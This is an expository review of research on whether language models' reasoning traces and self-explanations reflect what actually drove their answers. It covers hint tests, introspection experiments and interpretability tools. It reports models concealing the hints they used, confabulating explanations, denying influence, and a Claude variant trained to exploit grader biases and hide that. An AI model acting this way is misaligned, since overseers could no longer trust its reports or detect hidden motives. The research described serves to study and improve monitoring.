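Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the word search checked only whether the hint was mentioned. The traces evidently mention the professor almost every time but often go on to argue for the answer on other grounds. Whether this counts as crediting the professor depends partly on the definition. The professor's opinion is one of the least credited hints by Claude Sonnet 4's test but the most credited by the word search.

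Some models rank very differently under the two methods, although Young writes that the relative rankings stay stable. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh under Claude Sonnet 4, with 68.3%, and first under the other method, with 98.9%. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. In a companion paper that applies three classifiers to the same traces, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness, as these tests report it, is not an objective property of a model. That seems right for the exact percentages, but large differences between models may still be meaningful, since Seed-1.6-Flash came last under both methods.

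The wording of the hint probably also matters. Young's score for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's 39%, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, a changed version of the model and a more generous judge all contributed. Luo and colleagues used casual hints such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options" and got normalised scores of only 22.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and 12.0% for Gemma-4-12B. When they told the models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed, some answers still moved to the hinted option, but the scores fell to 1.9% and zero. Perhaps the instruction did more to discourage the models from mentioning the opinion than to stop them from using it.

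In August 2026, researchers reran the Anthropic test with its original hints on thirty models, ten of them versions of Claude. Anthropic had stated in 2025 that its newer models used such hints so rarely that the test was no longer informative. In the rerun, every model still followed the hints. Newer Claude models did so less often than older ones, especially when the hint was wrong, but still much more often than "essentially not at all", as Anthropic had described Claude Opus 4 in some settings.

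The rerun did not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, and the researchers found no explanation. By Claude Opus 4.8's judgment, the model also acknowledged using the hints much more often, but when the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same traces, the score was close to Anthropic's.

One of R1's traces shows how two judges can disagree about whether a trace credits a hint. The question was what a hospital should do about a mentally competent 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin, and leaked grading code gave the answer as B, a court-appointed guardian. In the trace, R1 repeatedly argued for C, respecting her refusal. It kept returning to the code and at one point said it would choose B because of it, but ended on C. It then answered B, citing the patient's isolation and age. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the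 trace credited the hint, since only the code had favoured B. Claude 3 Opus judged that it did not, since R1 had argued against using the code in it. Both readings are defensible, so a percentage based on thousands of such judgments can depend on the judge.

For the newest closed models, the judge reads only a summary of the trace, because OpenAI, Google and, for its recent models, Anthropic don't release the raw text. In the rerun, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most other models did. Their summaries rarely credited the hints, but may have left out mentions that the traces contained. Scores based on summaries can't be compared directly with those of open models or older versions of Claude.

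### Right hints and wrong hints

All thirty models in the rerun credited wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap came from chance changes of answer that the formula misses. On a second try without a hint, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly answered about 31% of the questions it had first got wrong. Dropping every question that a model ever got right without a hint narrowed the median gap to 19 points, but every model still had a gap.

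Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a much larger difference. They tested R1 on 445 logic puzzles with either a harmful or a helpful hint. It acknowledged a strong harmful hint 94.6% of the time and helpful hints less than 2% of the time. R1 also rechecked its answers significantly less when the hint was helpful, so the hint was affecting its behaviour even though R1 rarely mentioned it in its trace. The low rate for helpful hints therefore can't be explained just by R1 ignoring them and solving the puzzles alone.

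The difference probably arises because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, and the model usually has to mention the hint in the trace to deal with the conflict. A correct hint agrees with the working, so the model can use it without mentioning it. If so, users would get the least warning of a hidden reason when the agent's decision was good.

*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models with scrambled traces, uses a newer version of the test with only wrong hints, and only on questions that the model gets right without them. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. This design largely removes the need to correct for chance. But models mention wrong hints more readily, so the paper's scores are probably higher than they would be for helpful influences.

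### What reaches the final answer

Most users read an agent's final answer but not its trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had chosen a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint. Both texts contained such words in 32.4% of cases, only the trace did in 55.4%, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used such words in 93.0% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers.

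The gap is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The word lists include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily turn up somewhere in a trace of several thousand tokens for unrelated reasons. A short answer has less room for stray matches. Still, none of GPT-OSS-120B's answers contained even a stray match, and someone who read only those answers would almost certainly not have learned about the hint. (Whether a model would mention it if the user asked afterwards is a separate matter.)

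### Whether silence is unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the hint test is too strict. Any readable account of a network's computation leaves something out, so a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The paper also found that models mentioned hints much more often when allowed more computation for their responses, up to 90% in some settings, and concludes that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness. This is unlikely to explain Anthropic's results, since the traces that omitted the hint there were the longer ones.

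The paper also reports that a hint the trace never mentions can still change the answer by changing the written steps. *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* similarly proposes that sentences appear in a trace because they help with the task, that mentioning the hint often doesn't help, and that the hint instead nudges the reasoning along the way. In the flight case, the nonstop flight's place at the top of the list might lead the program to consider it first and look for its advantages. The written comparison with Denver would then have contributed to the booking, and would leave out only why the program looked for the nonstop flight's advantages.

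This makes some traces that omit the hint more truthful than the hint test suggests, because their steps are not made up after the fact. They are still not good explanations, because the omission can mislead anyone trying to predict what the model will do. Luo and colleagues took questions on which a hint had changed a model's answer and had a second model predict the first model's response to a related question. The second model did worse after reading Gemma's explanation than after seeing only Gemma's answer. It also did worse with Qwen's explanation, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

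### Contradictions without a planted hint

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used a less artificial test than exam questions with hidden answer keys. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", with no hints planted in them. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They asked each question ten times.

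One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. In a closer test with 200 responses to each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered that the river is not south of the salt flat, and correctly explained that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no 63% of the time. In the example printed in the paper, its explanation was that one place can't meaningfully be south of another on a different continent. Each explanation might persuade someone who saw only one question, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards "no" and produced an argument to fit. In other pairs, models changed the facts instead, for example by giving the same film two different release dates.

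Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no across similar questions. By this standard, 13% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. A much larger budget raised Sonnet's figure to 0.25%. On many questions, Sonnet declined to answer for lack of information when it had the smaller budget, but invented reasons for a yes or a no when it had the larger one.

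Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may change which facts the model recalls, and so honestly lead it to a different answer. But they could partly detect the lean towards yes or no in the model's activations before it had written any reasoning, which is evidence against this explanation. Differences in recall also don't easily explain why a model would switch standards between the two questions in a pair, as with the salt flat. The study's low rates for reasoning models aren't comparable with hint-test scores, because a hint test counts only cases where the model followed the hint, while the study counts all pairs, most of which gave the model little reason to go wrong.

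### Hints that need working out

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied to Anthropic's study in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It agreed that nobody should take everything in a trace at face value, but argued that developers only need a trace to contain enough to monitor the model in practice, not every influence on every problem. METR mainly argued that the hints in the earlier tests were trivial to use, since a model that reads "the answer is C" can copy the C without writing anything about it. When METR made the clue hard enough that a model had to work out what it meant, the traces were informative about how the model had used it.

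The limit on sequential steps explains why. Suppose a hint says that the correct option is number (7 × 6 − 5) × 3 − 109. This takes four operations, and the toy model can do only two per token, so it has to write down 37 before it can get to option 2. A reader who sees 37 in a trace about geography will know that the model is using something other than geography.

This result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that traces mention hints less often on harder questions, because the two concern different kinds of difficulty. A hard question makes the model less sure of its own answer but leaves the hint just as easy to copy, whereas the model has to work through a hard hint before it can influence the answer.

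*CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (2026), a blog post, extends an earlier experiment on Google's Gemini models to 11 models from six families. It reports that models often followed simple hints without saying so, well above the baseline rate. They followed hints that required computation only about as often as expected by chance, which partly explains why those hints had little hidden influence. How often a model followed simple hints did not predict how often it failed to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed the most but omitted them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 omitted them most often and followed only a moderate number.

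By this standard, the order of a list of flights, a brand name and a "best seller" label are all simple influences. Any of them can sway an agent without written reasoning steps, so METR's argument gives little reason to expect the agent's trace to mention them.

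## What models say about themselves when asked afterwards

If the trace leaves out the order of the list, the user can still ask the travel program why it booked the $260 flight. The program will almost certainly answer, but how reliable the answer is depends on what remains of the computation that chose the flight and whether the model uses what remains.

### What the second computation can reach

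When a user asks "How did you get that?", the model runs a new calculation, scoring possible words of an explanation instead of the possible clicks it scored earlier. If the user asks in a new session, or if the software has dropped the search page and the trace to save space, the model has only the record of the booking. Any other model could explain the booking equally well from the same record.

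More of the original computation survives in an unbroken conversation. Each layer of a transformer can look up what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, so many activations from the moment of the booking remain available. The final scores do not, because the last layer produces them and no higher layer can read them. The model receives only the token that the software picked. If the software picked that token at random and the $260 flight had a 40% chance, the random draw is part of the true explanation, but it happened outside the model.

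The model may also explain its choice without using the activations it could look up. It learned to write explanations largely from text in which people explain themselves, and anyone who saw only the search page could write a convincing reason for choosing a nonstop flight.

### Carrying the one

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of an explanation that doesn't match the computation. The researchers used circuit tracing, which follows how parts of a network affect each other, to see how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes. One roughly estimates that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is near 92. The other handles only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is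 closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers also traced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same two routes. The model's account is right about adding 6 and 9. The rest describes the method taught in school, but the traced routes contain no carried 1.

The researchers think the model learned to do sums and to explain them separately. Training on sums favoured whatever internal method gave the right result, while training on human text taught the model what explanations of sums look like. Circuit tracing works through an approximate copy of the model, and the researchers say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model could be carrying digits in a part of the computation that the tracing missed, but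 they found no evidence of this.

### The shoppers and the stockings

People also misreport why they did things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers picked the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right nearly four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, almost everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their choices and instead give a plausible reason. As evidence, they noted that people who had only heard such experiments described gave much the same reasons as the participants.

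The travel program that books the first flight on the list and talks about Denver is doing something very similar. Claude is too when it says it added 36 and 59 using the method taught in school, since an outsider asked how someone added those numbers would probably give the same answer.

But the shoppers were applying a theory about people to a person. A language model's theories about reasons come from text by and about people, so even an accurate theory of how people add can be wrong about how the model adds. Researchers have also been able to test models for self-knowledge in ways that are impossible with people. They can repeat the same decision thousands of times, change one thing, and inspect or alter the activations, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could not return a shopper to the moment before the choice and swap the stockings around.

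### Knowing more than an outsider

One approach tests whether a model knows things about itself that an equally well-informed outsider does not. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, what would be the second character of the model's response if someone asked it to continue "Near the summits of Mount"? If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

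Before being trained on examples of their own behaviour, models predicted it about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 such examples, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the examples were the only source of knowledge, the two should have predicted the first model's behaviour on new tasks about equally well.

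Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the same comparison to causes. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to exam questions and checked whether it changed the answer of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They balanced the questions so that the hint changed the answer to about half of them. They then trained a copy of Qwen and a copy of Meta's Llama to state whether the hint had changed Qwen's answer, and how.

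| What the models had to predict | The model itself | The other model |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 70B's answers (Binder and colleagues) | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's answers (Binder and colleagues) | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether a hint or a challenge changes Llama 70B's answer (Binder and colleagues) | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Whether and how a hint changes Qwen3-8B's answer (Li and colleagues) | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |

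More data did not close the gap for GPT-4o, whose accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on data that included no questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

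They suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the answer internally and then reading off its second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would also mean that the result has little to do with explanations, since the travel program could simulate a booking to find out which flight it would choose, but not why. In the one test of influences on an answer, the third row of the table, Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o.

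The result from Li and colleagues is more encouraging because it concerns questions about what caused an answer. Without the training, Qwen got 8.9% of these questions fully right. Its answers reported that the hint made a difference in 8.6% of cases, although the true share was about half. Training could therefore teach Qwen to report an influence that it rarely reported by default.

However, the trained copy was explaining the original, unchanged Qwen, so it was explaining a very similar model rather than itself. Other results in the paper suggest that a similar model can do this about as well as the model itself. The older Llama 3 scored 77.0 out of 100 at describing what patterns in Llama 3.1's activations stood for, and Llama 3.1 itself scored 76.2, which is not a significant difference. Qwen scored 70.3. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) similarly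 warns that a model may seem to know itself better than another model does merely because the two differ. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), reviewing such work, reports that similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage in judgments about language.

Someone who only wants good explanations has little reason to care whether they come from the model itself or from a related model that has been trained. The bigger limitation is that Li and colleagues used only one form of hint in training and testing, and only questions that the model answered immediately. An agent's user doesn't know in advance whether to ask about a hint, the order of a list or a phrase in the operator's instructions.

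### Noticing an injected concept

A different approach is to put something into a model's activations and see whether the model can report it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting a report as introspection:

1. It is accurate.
2. It would have been different if the internal state had been different.
3. The state affects the report inside the model, so the model isn't just reading its own earlier output and drawing conclusions.
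4. The model registers the state before putting it into words, and doesn't just blurt out whatever word the state favours.

Claude's account of carrying the 1 fails the first condition. To test for reports that pass, Lindsey recorded Claude's activations when someone asked it to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. This leaves a list of numbers, *v*, that roughly represents bread. During a later conversation on another subject, Lindsey changed the activations *h* in one layer to

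*h* + α · *v*

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether the model detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before writing the word and then named the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result. The prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept. Lindsey did not directly demonstrate the fourth condition.

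In another experiment, Lindsey forced Claude's reply to be an out-of-place "bread" and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey injected the bread concept into the activations before the forced word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on earlier activations as well as on the text. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites a further study in which models could still report an injection that had ended before the question came. A model's later answer can therefore sometimes draw on its earlier computation. But that answer can still be wrong, since Claude accepted "bread" as intended after the injection even though the word was forced in both cases.

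*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its usable responses, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected.

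Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people detect a real signal but make up a story about its content. Some of the models' apparent detection may not be real, because at one setting the injections also led Qwen to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that.

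Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials that left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. When the only options were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often called these trials injections. When the models could also choose "the prompt was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found a related confusion in models that also process images, which often said an injected concept was visible in the picture.

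Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well or better, so a model can succeed at those tasks without introspection.

Some researchers hold that real introspection requires a separate representation of the model's own states, and that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large would pass many current tests without one. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and where, but this does not settle whether those components represent the model's states in that sense. Users could do without such a representation if the reports reliably named the right cause, but the evidence for this is still weak because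 models are bad at naming causes. For example, a user told "Something on that page affected me" would not learn that the order of the list was responsible.

### Admitting a hint when asked

A model that rarely volunteers a cause might confirm it if the user named it. Mehta (2026) tested this in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, running 9,154 trials on 11 models in December 2025. Mehta added hints to exam questions that always pointed to a wrong answer, then asked each model whether it had noticed any hints and whether they had influenced its reasoning. With ordinary instructions, models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 responses, ranging from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B. When asked, they confirmed noticing it in 99.4%. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out.

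The numbers don't support that conclusion. The hint was still in the conversation when the follow-up question came, so a model could find it by rereading the text. Mehta never put the follow-up question to a model that had received no hint, and acknowledges that models may have said yes because the question suggested that answer. Many of the omissions were also harmless. Models chose the hinted answer in only 1,281 of the main experiment's 5,788 trials, and there is little reason to discuss a hint that was ignored. The hint tests described earlier avoid this problem by counting only cases where the hint changed the answer.

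An admission is evidence of an influence only if models make it more often when the influence is real:

odds after a yes = odds before × P(yes, if influenced) / P(yes, if not influenced)

Suppose the hint influenced 22% of the responses, the share that followed it in the main experiment. For 99.4% of all responses to get a yes, at least 99.2% of the uninfluenced ones must have got one. A yes is then at most 1.01 times as likely for an influenced response as for an uninfluenced one, so a model's yes about noticing the hint is almost no evidence that the hint changed its answer.

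It is less clear whether models admitted being influenced. In one example, GPT-5.2 named Jupiter as the Red Planet, as a hint suggested, and cited its Great Red Spot. When asked afterwards, it said the hint may have influenced it more than it had realised. That is probably true, but anyone reading the conversation would have guessed it. In the full results, Mehta also lists 382 cases in which a model followed a hint without mentioning it, and counts 317 of them as denials in the follow-up. This conflicts with the 99.4% figure, which allows only about 30 denials in the two conditions where nearly all the silent cases should fall. Perhaps these models admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them, in which case they behaved much like the shoppers.

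Mehta also told models, before they answered, to check for hints and report any they found. Every response in the main experiment then mentioned the hint, though in a later run with more types of hint the rate was 85 to 90%. But when the questions contained no hint, models given this instruction still reported a hint in 150 of 220 trials (68.2%). When asked to name the largest mammal, Claude Opus 4 listed as a possible hint the fact that "Blue Whale" was the obvious answer. In another comparison, the share of responses that followed the hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2% with the instruction, and accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. The questions were not matched across conditions, so they may account for part of the difference.

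Models can evidently report an influence too often or too rarely, depending on how someone asks. Untrained Qwen3-8B nearly always reported that a hint made no difference, while most of Mehta's models, when told to look for hints, reported ones that did not exist. To test whether the travel program's admissions mean anything, a researcher would have to ask "Did the order of the list affect your choice?" both when shuffling the list changes the booking and when it doesn't. A yes is informative only if it is more common when the booking changes.

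## Reading a model's internal states and putting them into words

If neither the trace nor a later answer can show whether the order of the list affected the travel program's choice, a researcher can examine the program's activations using any of three methods. Circuit tracing turns them into a diagram of what caused one output. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in a few paragraphs, and the Jacobian lens turns it into a ranked list of words.

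### Tracing one output backwards

Circuit tracing, which revealed the two routes by which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, works backwards from a single output. One number in an activation rarely means anything alone, so researchers first train a substitute for the part of each layer that does calculations within a token. The substitute does the same job using features, which are patterns that are usually inactive and become active for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. The tracing then has four steps:

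1. Run the prompt through the original model and record how strongly each token draws on each earlier one, which is called attention.
2. Run it again with the substitute in place and attention fixed at the recorded values. Where the features fail to reproduce what the original layer computed, add the difference as an error term.
3. Calculate how much each feature contributed to the score of the output token, then how much earlier features contributed to those, and so on back to the prompt.
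4. Drop the weak links and group features with similar meanings.

When attention is held fixed, the contributions to a feature add up. A feature with an activity of 3 and a link of strength 0.5 adds 1.5 to the feature it feeds. A diagram of these features and links is called an attribution graph. Researchers can test it by suppressing some features in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

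The graph leaves out a lot. The error terms affect the output but have no readable meaning. Because attention is fixed, the graph also can't explain why the model drew on one token more than another, which may be exactly how the top flight on a list gains its advantage. This helps explain the method's low success rate. (Another option is to train a sparse model that people can read without a substitute.)

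Reading a model's internal states can produce a causal explanation of its answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, along with a code tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, so a user would have assumed that the number came from the tool. The attribution graph showed that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and mostly relied on that. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, and it had more effect on the final answer than a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

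### Describing an activation in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built that graph to check an idea they had got from a natural language autoencoder, the method their paper introduces. It uses two extra copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the error

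loss = average of ‖ *h* − *R*(*V*(*h*)) ‖²

where *h* is the activation, *V*(*h*) is the text, *R*(*V*(*h*)) is the rebuilt activation, and the bars measure the distance between two lists of numbers. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more training encourages descriptions like that one. Nobody has to know in advance what any activation means. The researchers report the result as a share of the variation among activations:

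share recovered = 1 − loss / average of ‖ *h* − mean *h* ‖²

The versions for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where always guessing the mean activation would score 0 and a perfect copy would score 1.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as the score rose. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to focus on what a model reading the passage must be "thinking about". The style of these summaries persisted through later training, which is partly why the descriptions sound like thoughts.

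There is evidence that the descriptions also capture something the model uses. In one test, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and rebuilt the activations from both the original and edited versions. They then added the difference to the model's own activation. The model gave odd numbers more often after this change than after a random one. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

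Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the method's descriptions of Claude's internal states showed signs that Claude recognised a test on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether Claude would do damage while coding, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although Claude never said it suspected a test.

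These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the whole transcript if the description of even one suggested awareness of a test. If such descriptions were scattered at random, about 0.6% of them would be enough to give 26% of transcripts. The low rate for ordinary conversations, measured in the same way, makes it unlikely that the result is noise. But the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing tests, so a conversation about tests can be miscounted as suspicion of being tested. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than Claude stated openly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare conditions. Such comparisons gave plausible results, since rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered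 the figure or left it unchanged in all eleven tests.

Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that it had trained to exploit supposed biases in the automated graders used in training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover this motive, not just list the odd behaviours. With the descriptions but no access to the training data, it succeeded in only 12 to 15% of attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for reading activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model being audited, so its mentions of biased graders may reflect what it learned in that training rather than what was in the activations. This hardly matters for finding the motive, but it would matter for explaining why the model wrote a particular recipe as it did.

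### When the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions often include invented details. One description, from a prompt containing only the first line of a poem about a carrot, quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than specific claims, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but they can't check claims about the model's thoughts this way.

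In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to reduce these invented details in a version for the small model Qwen3-8B. For the last 50 rounds of training, they added a reward for claims that another model could verify, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Using the reward throughout training only made the descriptions vaguer. Given an announcement of a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary version placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the version trained with the reward throughout wrote "likely university setting".

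A deeper objection is that a description can be good enough to rebuild an activation without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training tests whether the text identifies the activation, which a sentence can do while wrongly explaining what the activation does. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "worried about the Denver connection" whenever the nonstop flight was at the top of the list. The reconstructor could learn to associate this phrase with that kind of page and rebuild the activation very well, even though the description would be as misleading as the travel program's own answer.

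Some of Bazzani and Mossing's results support this. As training continued, the score for rebuilding activations kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method behind a maths answer, and less useful for working out when a book was written. The extra accuracy evidently came from information less useful to a reader.

The verbalizer and reconstructor are less likely to have developed a private code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. The verbalizer might also just guess the nearby text and rewrite it, which *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls text inversion. The paper tested models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it, and the descriptions named the word at 14 to 27% of positions. The verbalizer can't have copied the word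 from the text, but it might have guessed it from the hints. Bazzani and Mossing offer further evidence against text inversion. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's age group or native language better from descriptions of its activations than from the writing itself.

The method also takes a lot of compute, which limits its use. Training a version for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The method then generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so it is impractical to apply it to every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A long agent run can exceed that length, so someone has to choose which tokens to examine.

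### The words a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens is much cheaper to use, because reading an activation takes little more than one multiplication. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer *l* they calculate

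*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the activation after layer *l* at token *t*, and *h*(final, *t′*) is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The fraction stands for a Jacobian, which is a table of sensitivities. If raising one number in the earlier activation by 0.1 raises a number in the final activation by 0.03, the table's entry for that pair is 0.3.

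For any one prompt, the table mixes the model's general readiness to express an idea with how it uses that idea in that particular text. The researchers average over 1,000 prompts and many pairs of tokens to keep only the general part. To read an activation, they multiply it by the averaged table, *J*(*l*), and apply the model's own final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The readout is the few tokens with the highest scores.

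When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the part of the activations that represents "spider" with the part for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the unstated middle step changed the answer as expected 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

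About 25 words are active at a time, and the parts of an activation that correspond to them never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations. Yet reasoning and reporting depend mostly on these parts. The researchers had Claude think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's activation pattern into the part the lens can express in words, about 6 to 7% of its variation, and the rest. Replacing the first part with another item's put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Replacing the rest did so 5% of the time, and never when the researchers kept the new item from re-entering the first part.

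Other tasks hardly depend on these words. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also tested a wider range of tasks by removing the ten most active words at every token. Accuracy fell to near zero on questions with an unstated middle step but barely changed on multiple-choice exam questions and judgments of sentiment. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, which is consistent with the written steps serving as working memory.

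Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set of words to the global workspace, which in one theory of the human mind makes a few items at a time available to many mental processes. If the same representations serve both speech and silent reasoning, changing what a model would say about a situation should also change what it does there. The researchers tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which applied ethical principles to the task.

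The researchers then tested the trained model without interruption, on transcripts in which an agent had planted a fake software bug and had to report its progress. The average dishonesty score, where 1 means presenting the fake as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Removing 176 words related to ethics and reflection from the activations raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not affect the original model's score. In a second test, which used role-play with hidden instructions to deceive, removing such words undid only part of the improvement. The training therefore worked largely through words that the model was ready to output but did not.

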